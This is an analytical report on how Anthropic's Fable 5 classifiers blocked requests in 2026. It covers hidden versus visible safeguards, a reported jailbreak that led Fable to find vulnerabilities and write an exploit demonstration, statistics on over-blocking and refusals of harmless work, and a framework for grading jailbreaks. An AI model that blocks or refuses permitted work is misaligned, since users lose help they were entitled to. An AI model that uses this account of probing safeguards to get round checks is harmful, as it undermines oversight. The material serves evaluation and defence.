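Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised. It would now send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and give developers a reason for each one. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

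Willison also reproduced Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Suppose someone wants help with a forbidden task and sees a notice after every block. They can reword the request, try again, and use the notices to work out what is blocked. The developer then has to block more of the requests that resemble the forbidden task, including more from innocent users. Without notices, the same person would have trouble telling whether an attempt had worked. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined these classifiers, but gave no estimate. The limits affected so little traffic that even a tenfold increase would have reached only about 0.3% of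 it.

The same reasoning applies to the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, which were visible from the start, so some of their over-blocking results from being open with users. The number of blocks is also an incomplete measure of how safeguards affect users. Under the original policy, a weakened answer would not have counted as a block, even though it left the user worse off than a notice and an honest answer from Opus would have.

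### The July classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. CyberScoop reported that a second researcher had claimed a jailbreak, and that the administration reasoned that foreign adversaries could find jailbreaks if researchers in the United States could. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

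Anthropic didn't think the bypass was dangerous. The bypass had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. The company described the work as routine and defensive, and said Fable blocked it only as a precaution.

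Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government testers who tried the old and new safeguards agreed that they were very strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against others.

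As a result, the safeguards blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, as Anthropic announced along with the return. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it involve the same code, so a classifier adjusted to catch more attackers will probably stop programmers more often too.

By Anthropic's own account, the July classifier blocked more legitimate work to prevent something that weaker models could already do. The government could answer that the particular vulnerabilities mattered less than how quickly someone had got past the safeguards. If one method appeared within days, a more serious one might follow. Anthropic's comparison with other models addresses how much harm this bypass could do, but not the possibility of a more serious one.

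A before-and-after comparison by Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, suggests how much the change affected programmers. In *Fable 5 is back*, Mercor reported that the returned Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks on its software engineering test at the first attempt, roughly 10 percentage points fewer than in June. The model remained in first place and still did better than Opus 4.8, which solved 45.3%. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional services hardly changed, as one would expect if a classifier that reacts to code caused the drop.

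Mercor attributed the loss to blocked prompts going to Opus 4.8. Fable's June score was about 65%, some 20 points above that of Opus. If the switch to Opus explains the whole 10-point loss, which is half of that gap, then Opus was doing roughly half of the tasks. The true share could be quite different, because the blocked tasks may have been harder or easier than average, and Fable may have finished part of a task before the switch.

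Mercor's comparison doesn't measure how often the classifier blocked real programmers, because benchmark tasks may be harder than most daily work and look more suspicious. But Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

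By then Anthropic was promising about 85% fewer blocks in biology and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. These percentages depend on the starting point. In biology, the June classifiers had blocked nearly everything, so there was a lot of room to improve. In cybersecurity, the July classifier had raised blocks above their launch level. If it had doubled them, for example, a 60% cut would leave programmers with only 20% fewer blocks than in June.

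## What was changed between June and November 2026?

Blocked requests on Fable fell on three occasions after the model returned in July. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on 7 August, changed the cybersecurity rules with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and reported fewer blocks in both fields with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It explained the first two changes in some detail, but the cause of the November fall is much less clear.

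### August: a retrained biology classifier

The August update replaced the classifier that had blocked almost every biology question since June. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them. It then checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. "Generally" allows for some misses, and the post describes this check without giving a miss rate.

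Making the June classifier less sensitive probably wouldn't have worked well, though it would have been quicker. The June rules treated nearly all of biology as forbidden, so the classifier presumably didn't score a school question about cells much lower than a question about altering a virus. A less sensitive setting would have let through some of both. With new examples, the classifier could learn to tell them apart.

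In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced all biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%, whether or not the requests were harmless. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next model, instead said that the same update made the safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Suppose the June classifier caused 100 fallbacks, 80 on elementary questions and 20 on research. If the 85% reduction applies only to elementary questions and all the research stays blocked, 12 elementary and 20 research fallbacks remain, an overall fall of 68%. If 98 of the 100 had been on elementary questions, the overall fall would be about 83%, and the two descriptions would nearly agree. So if both descriptions are accurate, the June classifier mostly stopped schoolwork and health questions, and very little of what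 it stopped was the research Anthropic was worried about. This is plausible for products that few professional biologists use.

The effect on total fallbacks depends on what share of them were in biology. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by about 43% if biology accounted for half of it, but by only 17% if biology accounted for a fifth. Someone who used Fable only for programming would probably have noticed no difference in August.

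Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other dual-use research stayed blocked. To explain why, Anthropic pointed out that scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several governments probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

By the August update, biologists whose questions were still blocked probably also got better answers, because those questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the older model used in June. A count of fallbacks doesn't capture this improvement.

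### September: a new rule for finding software flaws

The main change in Fable 5.1 was that anyone could use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Fable still blocked the same search in a binary, the program after it has been translated into machine instructions. Anthropic's reason, given in the system card for the 5.1 models, was that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Opus 5 already followed this rule.

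The July rules had sorted these searches by how hard the flaws were to find, which is difficult to know in advance. The new rule depends on whether the user has submitted source code or a binary, which is usually obvious, so it is much easier for a classifier to apply. It is also cruder, because an attacker can read open-source code as easily as a defender can, and Anthropic conceded that some people examine binaries for innocent reasons. The programmer with the image viewer could now ask Fable to list the program's weaknesses, but a researcher checking a commercial program without its source code could not.

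The classifier also became less likely to interrupt clearly defensive work, such as writing secure code, repairing known flaws and responding to an attack in progress. To measure this, Anthropic sampled users' cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to select the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though still more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Real conversations make a better test than invented ones, but the language model selected them by applying Anthropic's own policy, so the test doesn't measure whether security professionals would agree with that policy.

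### Two versions of the 60% figure

The September announcement described the improvement in cybersecurity in two ways. Near the top, it said there would be "60% fewer false positives". Further down, it said Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. These are different quantities, because an intervention is any block, including a correct one.

Suppose the old classifier intervened 100 times, 80 times on harmless requests and 20 times on harmful ones. If the new classifier makes 60% fewer false positives and still catches everything harmful, it intervenes 52 times (32 on harmless requests and 20 on harmful ones), a 48% fall. False positives and total interventions could both fall by 60% only if almost all the old interventions were false positives, or if blocks on harmful requests also fell by about 60%. The first is more likely, since few Claude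 Code users are attackers. Anthropic may also have measured one quantity and loosely described it as the other.

The average number of interventions per session can also fall even if the classifier is just as strict as before. If a new model needs fewer steps to finish a job, the classifier has fewer chances to intervene in each session.

Anthropic explained that false positives had fallen partly because Fable could now search for vulnerabilities. In the announcement, a "false positive" is any benign content that the system flags, including a well-meaning programmer's blocked search. The system card uses the term more narrowly, leaving out anything Anthropic meant to block. By that definition, the old classifier made no error when it blocked a search that the old rules prohibited. Some of the 60% drop therefore reflects a change in what Anthropic wanted to block, and the announcement doesn't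 say how much.

The baseline for Anthropic's comparison is also uncertain. Anthropic compared the number of interventions with the number under "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter ones from July. However, according to the system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so the September update did more than undo the July increase.

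### A wide safety margin in September

Although Fable 5.1 blocked less, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had "opted for a wider safety margin" in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, while it worked on making the classifiers more robust and reducing false positives. It warned that Fable would continue to block some benign and borderline requests.

The system card's reference to a wider margin could mean either that Anthropic had increased the margin or only that Fable's margin was wider than that of Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card published on the forum LessWrong, adopts the first reading, which is a natural one. The second is possible because the sentence directly follows a comparison with Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. On either reading, Anthropic kept the margin wide, so the September fall must have come mainly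 from the new rule and better classification.

Safeguards with a wide margin also intervene in harmless tasks, and Anthropic's own benchmark results give some idea of the effect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which models complete programming tasks through a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which is the same model, scored 55.8%. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributed the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.8 completed the tasks on which those safeguards intervened, and that this probably lowered Fable's scores.

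Each switch to Opus can reduce the number of tasks Fable solves by at most one. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they must have been triggered on at least 5% of the attempts, and probably on more, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of those tasks anyway. A score on a benchmark of difficult tasks doesn't transfer directly to everyday programming, but it suggests that a serious programmer could still run into the cybersecurity classifier fairly often after the September update.

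Penetration testing, writing exploits and searching binaries for flaws stayed blocked. In biology, Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using on Fable 5, including the August classifier. The 85% figure for biology that Axios reported alongside the September release refers to the August improvement, though the coverage may have suggested a second one.

Two other changes in September affected safeguards that the number of blocked requests doesn't reflect. Anthropic made it harder to copy the model's abilities through distillation by restricting how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. It also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that monitors for misuse while customers' data stay in their own cloud storage. Until that system was ready, eligible companies could use Fable without Anthropic keeping any of their data, which temporarily loosened a safeguard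 for those customers.

### November: a fall without a clear cause

Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The cause is unclear. Anthropic's product page describes where blocked requests go and who can apply for looser safeguards, but not how the classifiers differ from those on Fable 5.1.

A change in the list of forbidden cybersecurity work is unlikely to explain the drop in blocked requests. Fable 5.2 still blocks the three activities named in the September announcement. Anthropic could have changed smaller rules within or around these categories, but it did not open up a whole area of work, as it had with source code in September.

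Something must have changed in biology after Fable 5.1, since that model had the same safeguards there as its predecessor. Fable 5.2 still blocks most research-level biology. "Most" could mean that Anthropic now allows some research it used to block, or it could just be a looser description of the old rule.

Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the summary of the main model's training in the 5.2 system card and those in earlier cards. This is weak evidence about what changed, because such summaries are very general and the classifiers are separate systems with their own training.

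Changes in Fable itself could also have reduced the number of blocks. The classifiers check its answers as well as the user's requests, so if Fable 5.2 brings up security matters less often during ordinary programming jobs, it will trigger fewer blocks even with an identical classifier. Nothing published about the release confirms or rules this out, so a fall in blocks does not necessarily mean that the classifier improved.

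The timing is consistent with Anthropic having narrowed the safety margin. In September, it said it would keep the wide margin while it improved the classifiers, and two months later it reported far fewer blocks. It may have decided that the classifiers were now good enough, which would fit its stated plan, but this is a guess.

### Four ways to reduce blocks

A company can cut the number of blocked requests in four quite different ways. The programmer with the image viewer could benefit from any of them:

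1. **A narrower list of forbidden work.** The programmer asks Fable to search the source code for weaknesses. Fable used to block many such requests, and Anthropic now allows them. The classifier does what its rules require in both cases.
2. **Better separation.** The programmer asks Fable to fix a crash. The rules always allowed this, but the old classifier sometimes mistook it for an attack and the new one doesn't.
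3. **A smaller safety margin.** The programmer asks Fable to scan the project's public website for open connections. This is low-risk dual use, and Anthropic used to block much of it as a precaution. It now accepts slightly more risk and lets the request through.
4. **Verified access.** The programmer wants a working exploit to show that the crash is serious. Fable still blocks the request, but the programmer's employer has joined a verification programme, so the request goes to Mythos instead and never appears in Fable's count.

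Better separation of harmful from harmless requests can spare harmless users without helping attackers. A narrower list or a smaller margin also lets through any harmful requests in the newly permitted area. The safety of verified access depends on how well Anthropic checks the applicants.

| Update | Narrower list | Better separation | Smaller margin | Verified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August (biology) | No, dual-use research stayed blocked | Yes, according to Anthropic | Yes | Little or none |
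| September (cybersecurity) | Yes, source-code searches | Yes, on defensive coding | No | Probably little, since verified security teams could not yet use Mythos |
| November (both fields) | Unlikely in cybersecurity, unclear in biology | Unknown | Unknown | Programmes had grown, effect on blocks unknown |

The diagram in the August post puts everyday biology inside the safety margin, as harmless material that Anthropic had blocked out of caution, and shows the boundary moving through that margin towards the dual-use region. Since the June rules covered nearly the whole subject, the change could instead be described as a shorter list of forbidden work. Anthropic also said that the classifier had become better at noticing subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions. It therefore claimed both a smaller margin and a better classifier, and the 85% doesn't show how much each contributed.

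### The verification programmes

Anthropic expanded both of its verification programmes during the autumn. At the start of September, the Cyber Verification Program offered certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic promised to add Mythos "in the near future". By November, members could apply to use Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This was a large improvement for penetration testers. In September, Anthropic had recommended Opus 5 to them in the system card, although it was clearly weaker at security work than the model they couldn't use.

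Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. Participants use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place, so a verified biologist gets help with virology but has no special permission to write exploits.

When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad. In the November announcement, Anthropic described both programmes as "recently expanded".

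Unlike a classifier, a verification programme can check who applicants are, where they work and what they need the model for. But it favours people whose employer can vouch for them. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist in a country the programme doesn't yet cover may have an equally good reason to ask and still get the answer from Opus. Anyone who steals a verified account also gets its looser safeguards.

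The programmes can also reduce blocks on Fable without any change to Fable itself. If security companies cause 200 of every 1,000 blocks and all of those companies move to Mythos, blocks on Fable fall by 20%, but the remaining users see as many as before. Whether this contributed to the November figure depends on how Anthropic ran its trials. If it compared the old and new versions over the same weeks with similar users, the departures would affect both versions equally. If it compared November's users with September's, the departures could explain part of the fall.

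### Why the percentages don't multiply

The three announced falls in blocked requests can't be combined into one total, mainly because they cover different areas. The first fall, of 85%, covers only biology, the second, of 60%, covers only cybersecurity, and the third, of 55%, covers both. Combining them would wrongly give a total fall of about 97% since the summer.

Suppose Fable had blocked 100 biology requests and 100 cybersecurity requests before the updates. The August update would reduce the biology blocks to 15, and the September update would reduce the cybersecurity blocks to 40, leaving 55 of the original 200. The November reductions of 40% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity would then leave 9 and 16, or 25 in total. This is an overall fall of 87.5%, with nearly five times as many blocks remaining as the simple multiplication gives.

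Even the calculation for a single field is unreliable. In cybersecurity, two cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original number of blocks, but that original number is probably July's, not June's. If July's number was twice June's, blocks would have fallen by 68% since June rather than 84%.

Anthropic also measured something different each time. The August figure is for fallbacks across its products, the September figure is an average per session in Claude Code, and the November figure comes from trials on claude.ai, Claude Code and elsewhere. The classifiers would affect a programmer in Claude Code very differently from a patient asking about a blood test on claude.ai, so a percentage for one cannot be combined with a percentage for the other.

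People also change what they ask. A doctor who gave up on Fable in June may have returned after August with dozens of questions a week, a few of which the classifier still blocks. That doctor would have more requests blocked than in July, when they asked nothing, even though Fable is now far more useful to them.

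## How is over-blocking measured, and what does "55% fewer" mean?

Anthropic's 55% figure is the drop in the number of blocked requests. That number includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the figure is not a false positive rate. It also doesn't measure the share of users or jobs that a block interrupts. One update can change each of these measures by a different amount.

Anthropic appears to have compared blocks per request, since it described Fable 5.2 as blocking fewer requests. That comparison is fair only if both versions received similar traffic. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reported a 60% fall in a different measure, the average number of interventions per session in Claude Code. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for the software company Waxell, Kelly called that fall the main news for anyone running coding agents and argued that customers would now have to do some of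 the screening themselves.

### Requests, sessions and users

A session can be a single chat question or an agent job with hundreds of requests to the model over several hours. In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Heloir Yan (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June figure of under 5% counted sessions, and argued that it was reassuring for people who chat but not for people who run agents.

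The same session rate can describe very different classifiers. If 5% of sessions contain a block and each session is one request, the classifier blocks one request in 20. If each session has 500 calls, all equally likely to cause a block, it blocks only about one call in 10,000. The rate for agents is probably well above 5%, because the 5% is an average over all users and a long job has many more chances to set off a classifier than a short chat. A 5% rate would be tolerable for agents, since 19 jobs in 20 would finish without a block.

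A block may also do more damage in a long job. In Heloir Yan's example, Fable carries out the first 213 steps of a software migration and Opus 4.8 does step 214. A count of blocks gives that interruption the same weight as a blocked chat question that Opus answers well.

Counting affected users gives yet another result. Suppose 10 security engineers each get 80 blocks a week and 200 other users get one each, for a total of 1,000 blocks across 210 people. If an update cuts each engineer's blocks from 80 to 25 and changes nothing else, blocks fall by 55%, but the same 210 people still get blocked. If it removes the 200 single blocks instead, blocks fall by only 20%, but about 95% of the affected people stop getting blocked.

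### From fewer blocks to fewer mistakes

In another invented example, users send a million requests, of which the classifier is meant to stop 1,000. It blocks 990 of these, and it also blocks 9,000 of the other 999,000 by mistake, for a total of 9,990 blocks. This classifier is fairly accurate, since it catches 99% of what it should and stops less than 1% of everything else. Even so, about nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

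A new classifier then makes about 4,496 blocks on the same million requests, 55% fewer than before. If it still makes all 990 correct blocks, the other 3,506 are false positives. False positives, the blocks that affect harmless users, therefore fall from 9,000 to 3,506. That is a drop of about 61%, slightly more than the 55% drop in all blocks.

The difference depends on what share of the old blocks were correct. If that share is *c*, and the new classifier keeps every correct block, false positives fall by 55% divided by (1 − *c*). That is 61% when *c* is 10%, as in the example, and 69% when *c* is 20%. When *c* is 45%, it is 100%, which means no false positives would remain.

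The assumption fails if more than 45% of the old classifier's blocks were correct. The new classifier makes only 45 blocks for every 100 that the old one made, so it can't have kept more than 45 correct ones. By the same reasoning, the limit is 40% in cybersecurity, where blocks fell by about 60%, and 60% in biology, where they fell by about 40%.

The biology limit may matter in practice, because blocks on dual-use research may have made up a large share of the blocks that remained after the August update. These blocks count as correct here because Anthropic intended them. If they made up more than 60% of the remaining blocks, then Fable 5.2 now answers some questions that Anthropic meant Fable 5.1 to block, assuming that people asked similar things in both trials. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of old blocks that it considered correct.

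### A job of 500 calls

If an agent makes 500 calls to finish a job and each call has a 0.1% chance of being blocked (again, invented numbers), the chance that all 500 get through is 0.999^500, or about 61%. So about 39% of these jobs would have at least one blocked call.

If the chance of a block per call falls by 55%, to 0.045%, about 20% of jobs are blocked at least once, which is 49% fewer than before. The drop is smaller than 55% because some jobs used to have two or more blocks, and a job that goes from two blocks to one still counts as interrupted.

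This difference grows with the length of the job. With 5,000 calls, the average number of blocks per job falls by the full 55%, from 5 to 2.25, but the share of interrupted jobs falls only from 99% to 89%. A customer who needs a job to run entirely on Fable would therefore gain little from the update, and much less than one who only cares how much of the work goes to a weaker model.

The calculation treats calls as independent, but blocks probably cluster. An agent repairing a login system may set off the cybersecurity classifier repeatedly, while one formatting spreadsheets may never do so. With clustering, the same number of blocks would interrupt fewer jobs, but interrupt each of those jobs more often. A developer would therefore learn more from logging blocks in their own jobs than from applying either percentage to those jobs.

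### Why the starting rate matters

The reported 55% comes without a starting rate, so it doesn't show how many fewer requests are blocked. If the classifiers had been blocking 100 in every 10,000 requests, a 55% fall would spare 55 of those 100. If they had been blocking one in every 10,000, it would spare about one request in 18,000, and hardly anyone would notice. The June session figure can't serve as the starting rate, because Anthropic changed the classifiers in July, August and September.

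A large percentage drop can come from very few refusals. In a test reported in the 5.1 system card, Anthropic sent its models 300 harmless prompts about elections, using the claude.ai set-up. Fable 5 refused two of them (0.67%) and Fable 5.1 refused none, so refusals fell by 100%. But the margin of error was 0.93 percentage points, which is larger than Fable 5's refusal rate.

### What people asked in the trials

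The mix of requests also affects the overall figure. If the 55% is a weighted average of the 60% fall in cybersecurity and the 40% fall in biology, about three quarters of the old blocks must have been in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. All three percentages are rounded, which could shift that share by ten points or more, and the calculation leaves out smaller categories such as distillation. Still, most of the old blocks in the trials were probably cybersecurity blocks, which programmers are especially likely to encounter.

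With the same classifiers, the fall would have been 50% in a trial where the old blocks were split equally between the two fields, and about 40% in a trial at a medical school, where nearly all the blocks would be in biology. Anthropic could have accurately reported any of these figures. The percentage for a user's own field is therefore more useful to them than the combined one.

Even the percentages for single fields depend on the product. On claude.ai, a cybersecurity question might come from someone who wants to know whether an email is a scam. In Claude Code, the classifiers also process program files and long sequences of actions, which can resemble an attack even if the user never mentions security. An update that mainly helps with long coding jobs would look much better in a trial with a lot of Claude Code traffic than in one that was mostly chat.

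### Requests known to be harmless

Testers can measure over-blocking more directly by sending requests they know are harmless and counting how many the classifier blocks. The 120-question exam test did this for Fable 5. Anyone could repeat a test like that on a later version, and changes in what people ask wouldn't affect the result.

The main weakness of a 120-question test is its size. If a classifier wrongly blocks one ordinary request in 1,000, there is an 89% chance that the test will produce no blocks at all. Even 10,000 requests would produce only about 10 blocks before a 55% fall and 4 or 5 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A million requests would produce about 1,000 blocks before the fall and 450 after it. It is much easier to collect a million requests from live traffic than to prepare a million questions, so Anthropic has a good reason to run trials inside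 its products, even though it can't be sure which of the blocked requests were harmless.

Anthropic also uses smaller samples of conversations that are hard to classify. For the 5.1 models, it took conversations about finding vulnerabilities from the traffic that its monitoring probes pick up, and graded them with a language model. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches than Fable 5 and slightly fewer than Opus 5, though Anthropic thought the difference from Opus 5 was probably noise.

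Conversations like these look more suspicious than most, so classifiers will block a far larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. The sample is useful for comparing two classifiers, but not for estimating how often a user will be blocked.

A low block rate isn't enough by itself, because a classifier that never fired would have no false positives. Anthropic included Sonnet 5 in the same test for comparison, and Sonnet's safeguards missed some of the searches in binaries that they were supposed to stop.

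### How often the model itself refuses

Refusals need a separate test. For the 5.1 system card, Anthropic sent its models harmless requests on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and counted how often the models declined. Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers, so it measured only the models' own behaviour.

| Model | Harmless requests refused through the API | Harmless requests refused on claude.ai |
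|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The claude.ai results are higher because Anthropic adds a system prompt there, which is a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. These instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. This is a good trade-off because the model handled about five more harmful requests in every hundred safely, while refusing only about one more harmless request in 300.

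On claude.ai, refusals of harmless requests fell by 42% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. That drop amounts to one request in 400 on a test made up entirely of sensitive subjects, so it isn't comparable to the 55%. Refusals were already so rare in September that even eliminating them would have made little difference to most users. These figures also aren't directly comparable with those in other system cards, because Anthropic updates the test between releases, which slightly changes older models' scores.

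Refusals and blocks differ most in security work. Anthropic gave its models 61 sensitive but permitted requests in Claude Code, ten times each, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test. With no classifiers, Mythos 5.1 helped in 98.4% of the runs, compared with 99.0% for Mythos 5 and 99.7% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, so without its classifiers it would presumably help just as often. But those classifiers are designed to stop penetration testing, so a security professional who relied on the refusal figures would greatly underestimate how often their requests would be blocked.

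### Comparing Fable with Mythos on benchmarks

Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, any difference between their scores on a benchmark should come from the safeguards or from chance. This comparison measures how much the safeguards lower the score, not how often they intervene.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable attempted each of the 66 tasks 15 times, and Mythos attempted each 10 times. Anthropic put the standard error, a measure of chance variation, at 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The gap of about five points is roughly twice its own standard error, so it is probably real, but its true size could be from near zero to about ten points.

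The earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored about 42% and 45% on the same benchmark. The gap grew from about three points to five, although Anthropic said that the classifiers were intervening much less. This could be due to chance or to the improvement in the model. The gap depends on how many attempts Fable hands over and how much worse the fallback model does on them. For example, if Fable hands over a quarter of its attempts and Opus 4.8 does 20 points worse on those, the gap is 5 points. If the next Fable is 10 points better and hands over just as many, the gap grows to 7.5 points.

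Blocks can also lower a benchmark score very little. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the June tests, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined pass rate was still at least 22%, so if Fable 5 would have passed the diverted tasks at the same rate as the others, the diversions lowered its score by less than one point. A customer who saw only the final score would hardly suspect that another model had done some of the work.

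For version 5.2, Anthropic published a comparison of Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks based on scientists' research work. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Opus 5, the fallback model for biology, scored 29.0% on this benchmark in September. If one in 50 of Fable's attempts had gone to a model at that level, its score would have dropped by about a point. The 0.7-point gap suggests that very few did.

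However, the scores on this benchmark are less precise. In September, their standard errors were 3.5 to 4.5 points, mostly because a model tends to solve a given task either nearly every time or hardly ever, so the score depends heavily on which tasks are included. Part of that uncertainty cancels out when both releases attempt the same tasks, but a gap of 0.7 points still can't be distinguished from zero, and the true gap could be a few points.

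The safeguards lowered scores by five points in September and by less than one in November, but this doesn't show that their effect shrank, because the two figures come from benchmarks with different tasks, which would set off the classifiers at different rates. Anthropic did not include Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the table of scores on its 5.2 product page, and for Terminal-Bench-Science it gave a score for Fable 5.1 but none for Mythos 5.1. Neither benchmark can therefore be used to compare the safeguards' effect in the two versions.

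The published gaps probably also understate what specialists lose. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks and the protein design benchmark on that page, Anthropic gave scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. The classifiers should intervene most in these subjects, so the gap there could be much larger than on either Terminal-Bench test.

### Complaints about blocks and complaints about manner

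User reports can reveal problems that no benchmark covers, but users often can't tell what caused them. When Fable 5 returned in July, many people were convinced it had become less intelligent. As paddo recalled, the model was unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so these users were complaining about blocks without knowing it.

People can also make the opposite mistake and think a safeguard caused a preachy or dismissive answer from Fable. In Anthropic's automated tests of its models' behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on a measure called "wet blanket", which covers dismissing or moralising. Retraining a classifier would not improve either result, and a count of blocks does not include preachy or dismissive answers.

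For the November release, Anthropic reported that testers found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 clearer communicators than earlier versions, but this doesn't show how often the classifiers intervene. Outside measurements of blocks on Fable 5.2 seem scarce so far. Mercor could help by running its software engineering test on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 under the same conditions, since its June and July results showed how a stricter classifier affects the score.

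Until then, a complaint is easiest to interpret if the user says whether a notice naming an Opus model appeared, or if a developer recorded the category that the API returned. Complaints from Mythos customers also help, because they use the same model with looser safeguards. If they have the same complaint as Fable users, the cause is more likely to be the model's manner than the classifiers.

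## How was the strength of the safeguards tested?

Anthropic and several outside groups tested the safeguards by trying to get past them. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. In November it said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as strong as before, a claim that is harder to support than the earlier one.

A safeguard's strength can mean its coverage, the share of forbidden requests that the classifiers catch when people ask openly. It can also mean the time, skill or money someone needs to get past the classifiers on purpose. It also matters how many tasks a single jailbreak works on and how much harm an attacker could do with the answers.

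A classifier can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. Suppose one classifier misses one open request in every 100, and a second catches every open request but has a flaw that anyone who knows about it can use to get through. The second classifier has better coverage, but if someone posts the flaw online, that classifier gives almost no protection until the developers fix it. An update could therefore make a company's classifiers easier to defeat without changing their measured coverage.

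### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft framework for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks. It was developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because AI companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. The framework scores each jailbreak on four factors.

| Factor | Question | High score | Low score |
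|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up even experts | Other widely available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Many targets or methods | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
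| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker has to be at using language models. A jailbreak that produces many answers, only a few of which work, scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the ones that work.

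The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated informational, whatever its other scores would have been.

Anthropic can raise the resulting level but not lower it. It might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak was much more dangerous when combined with another.

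Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero.

This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the levels a poor measure of whether a classifier has become weaker. If other companies release better models, a jailbreak of Fable can fall from high to low without any change to Fable. The rating can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a secret technique.

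The framework also favours Anthropic's side in its June dispute with the government. The bypass that led to the export controls would probably rate at or near level 0, because other models could do the same work and the rating doesn't depend on how quickly researchers found the bypass.

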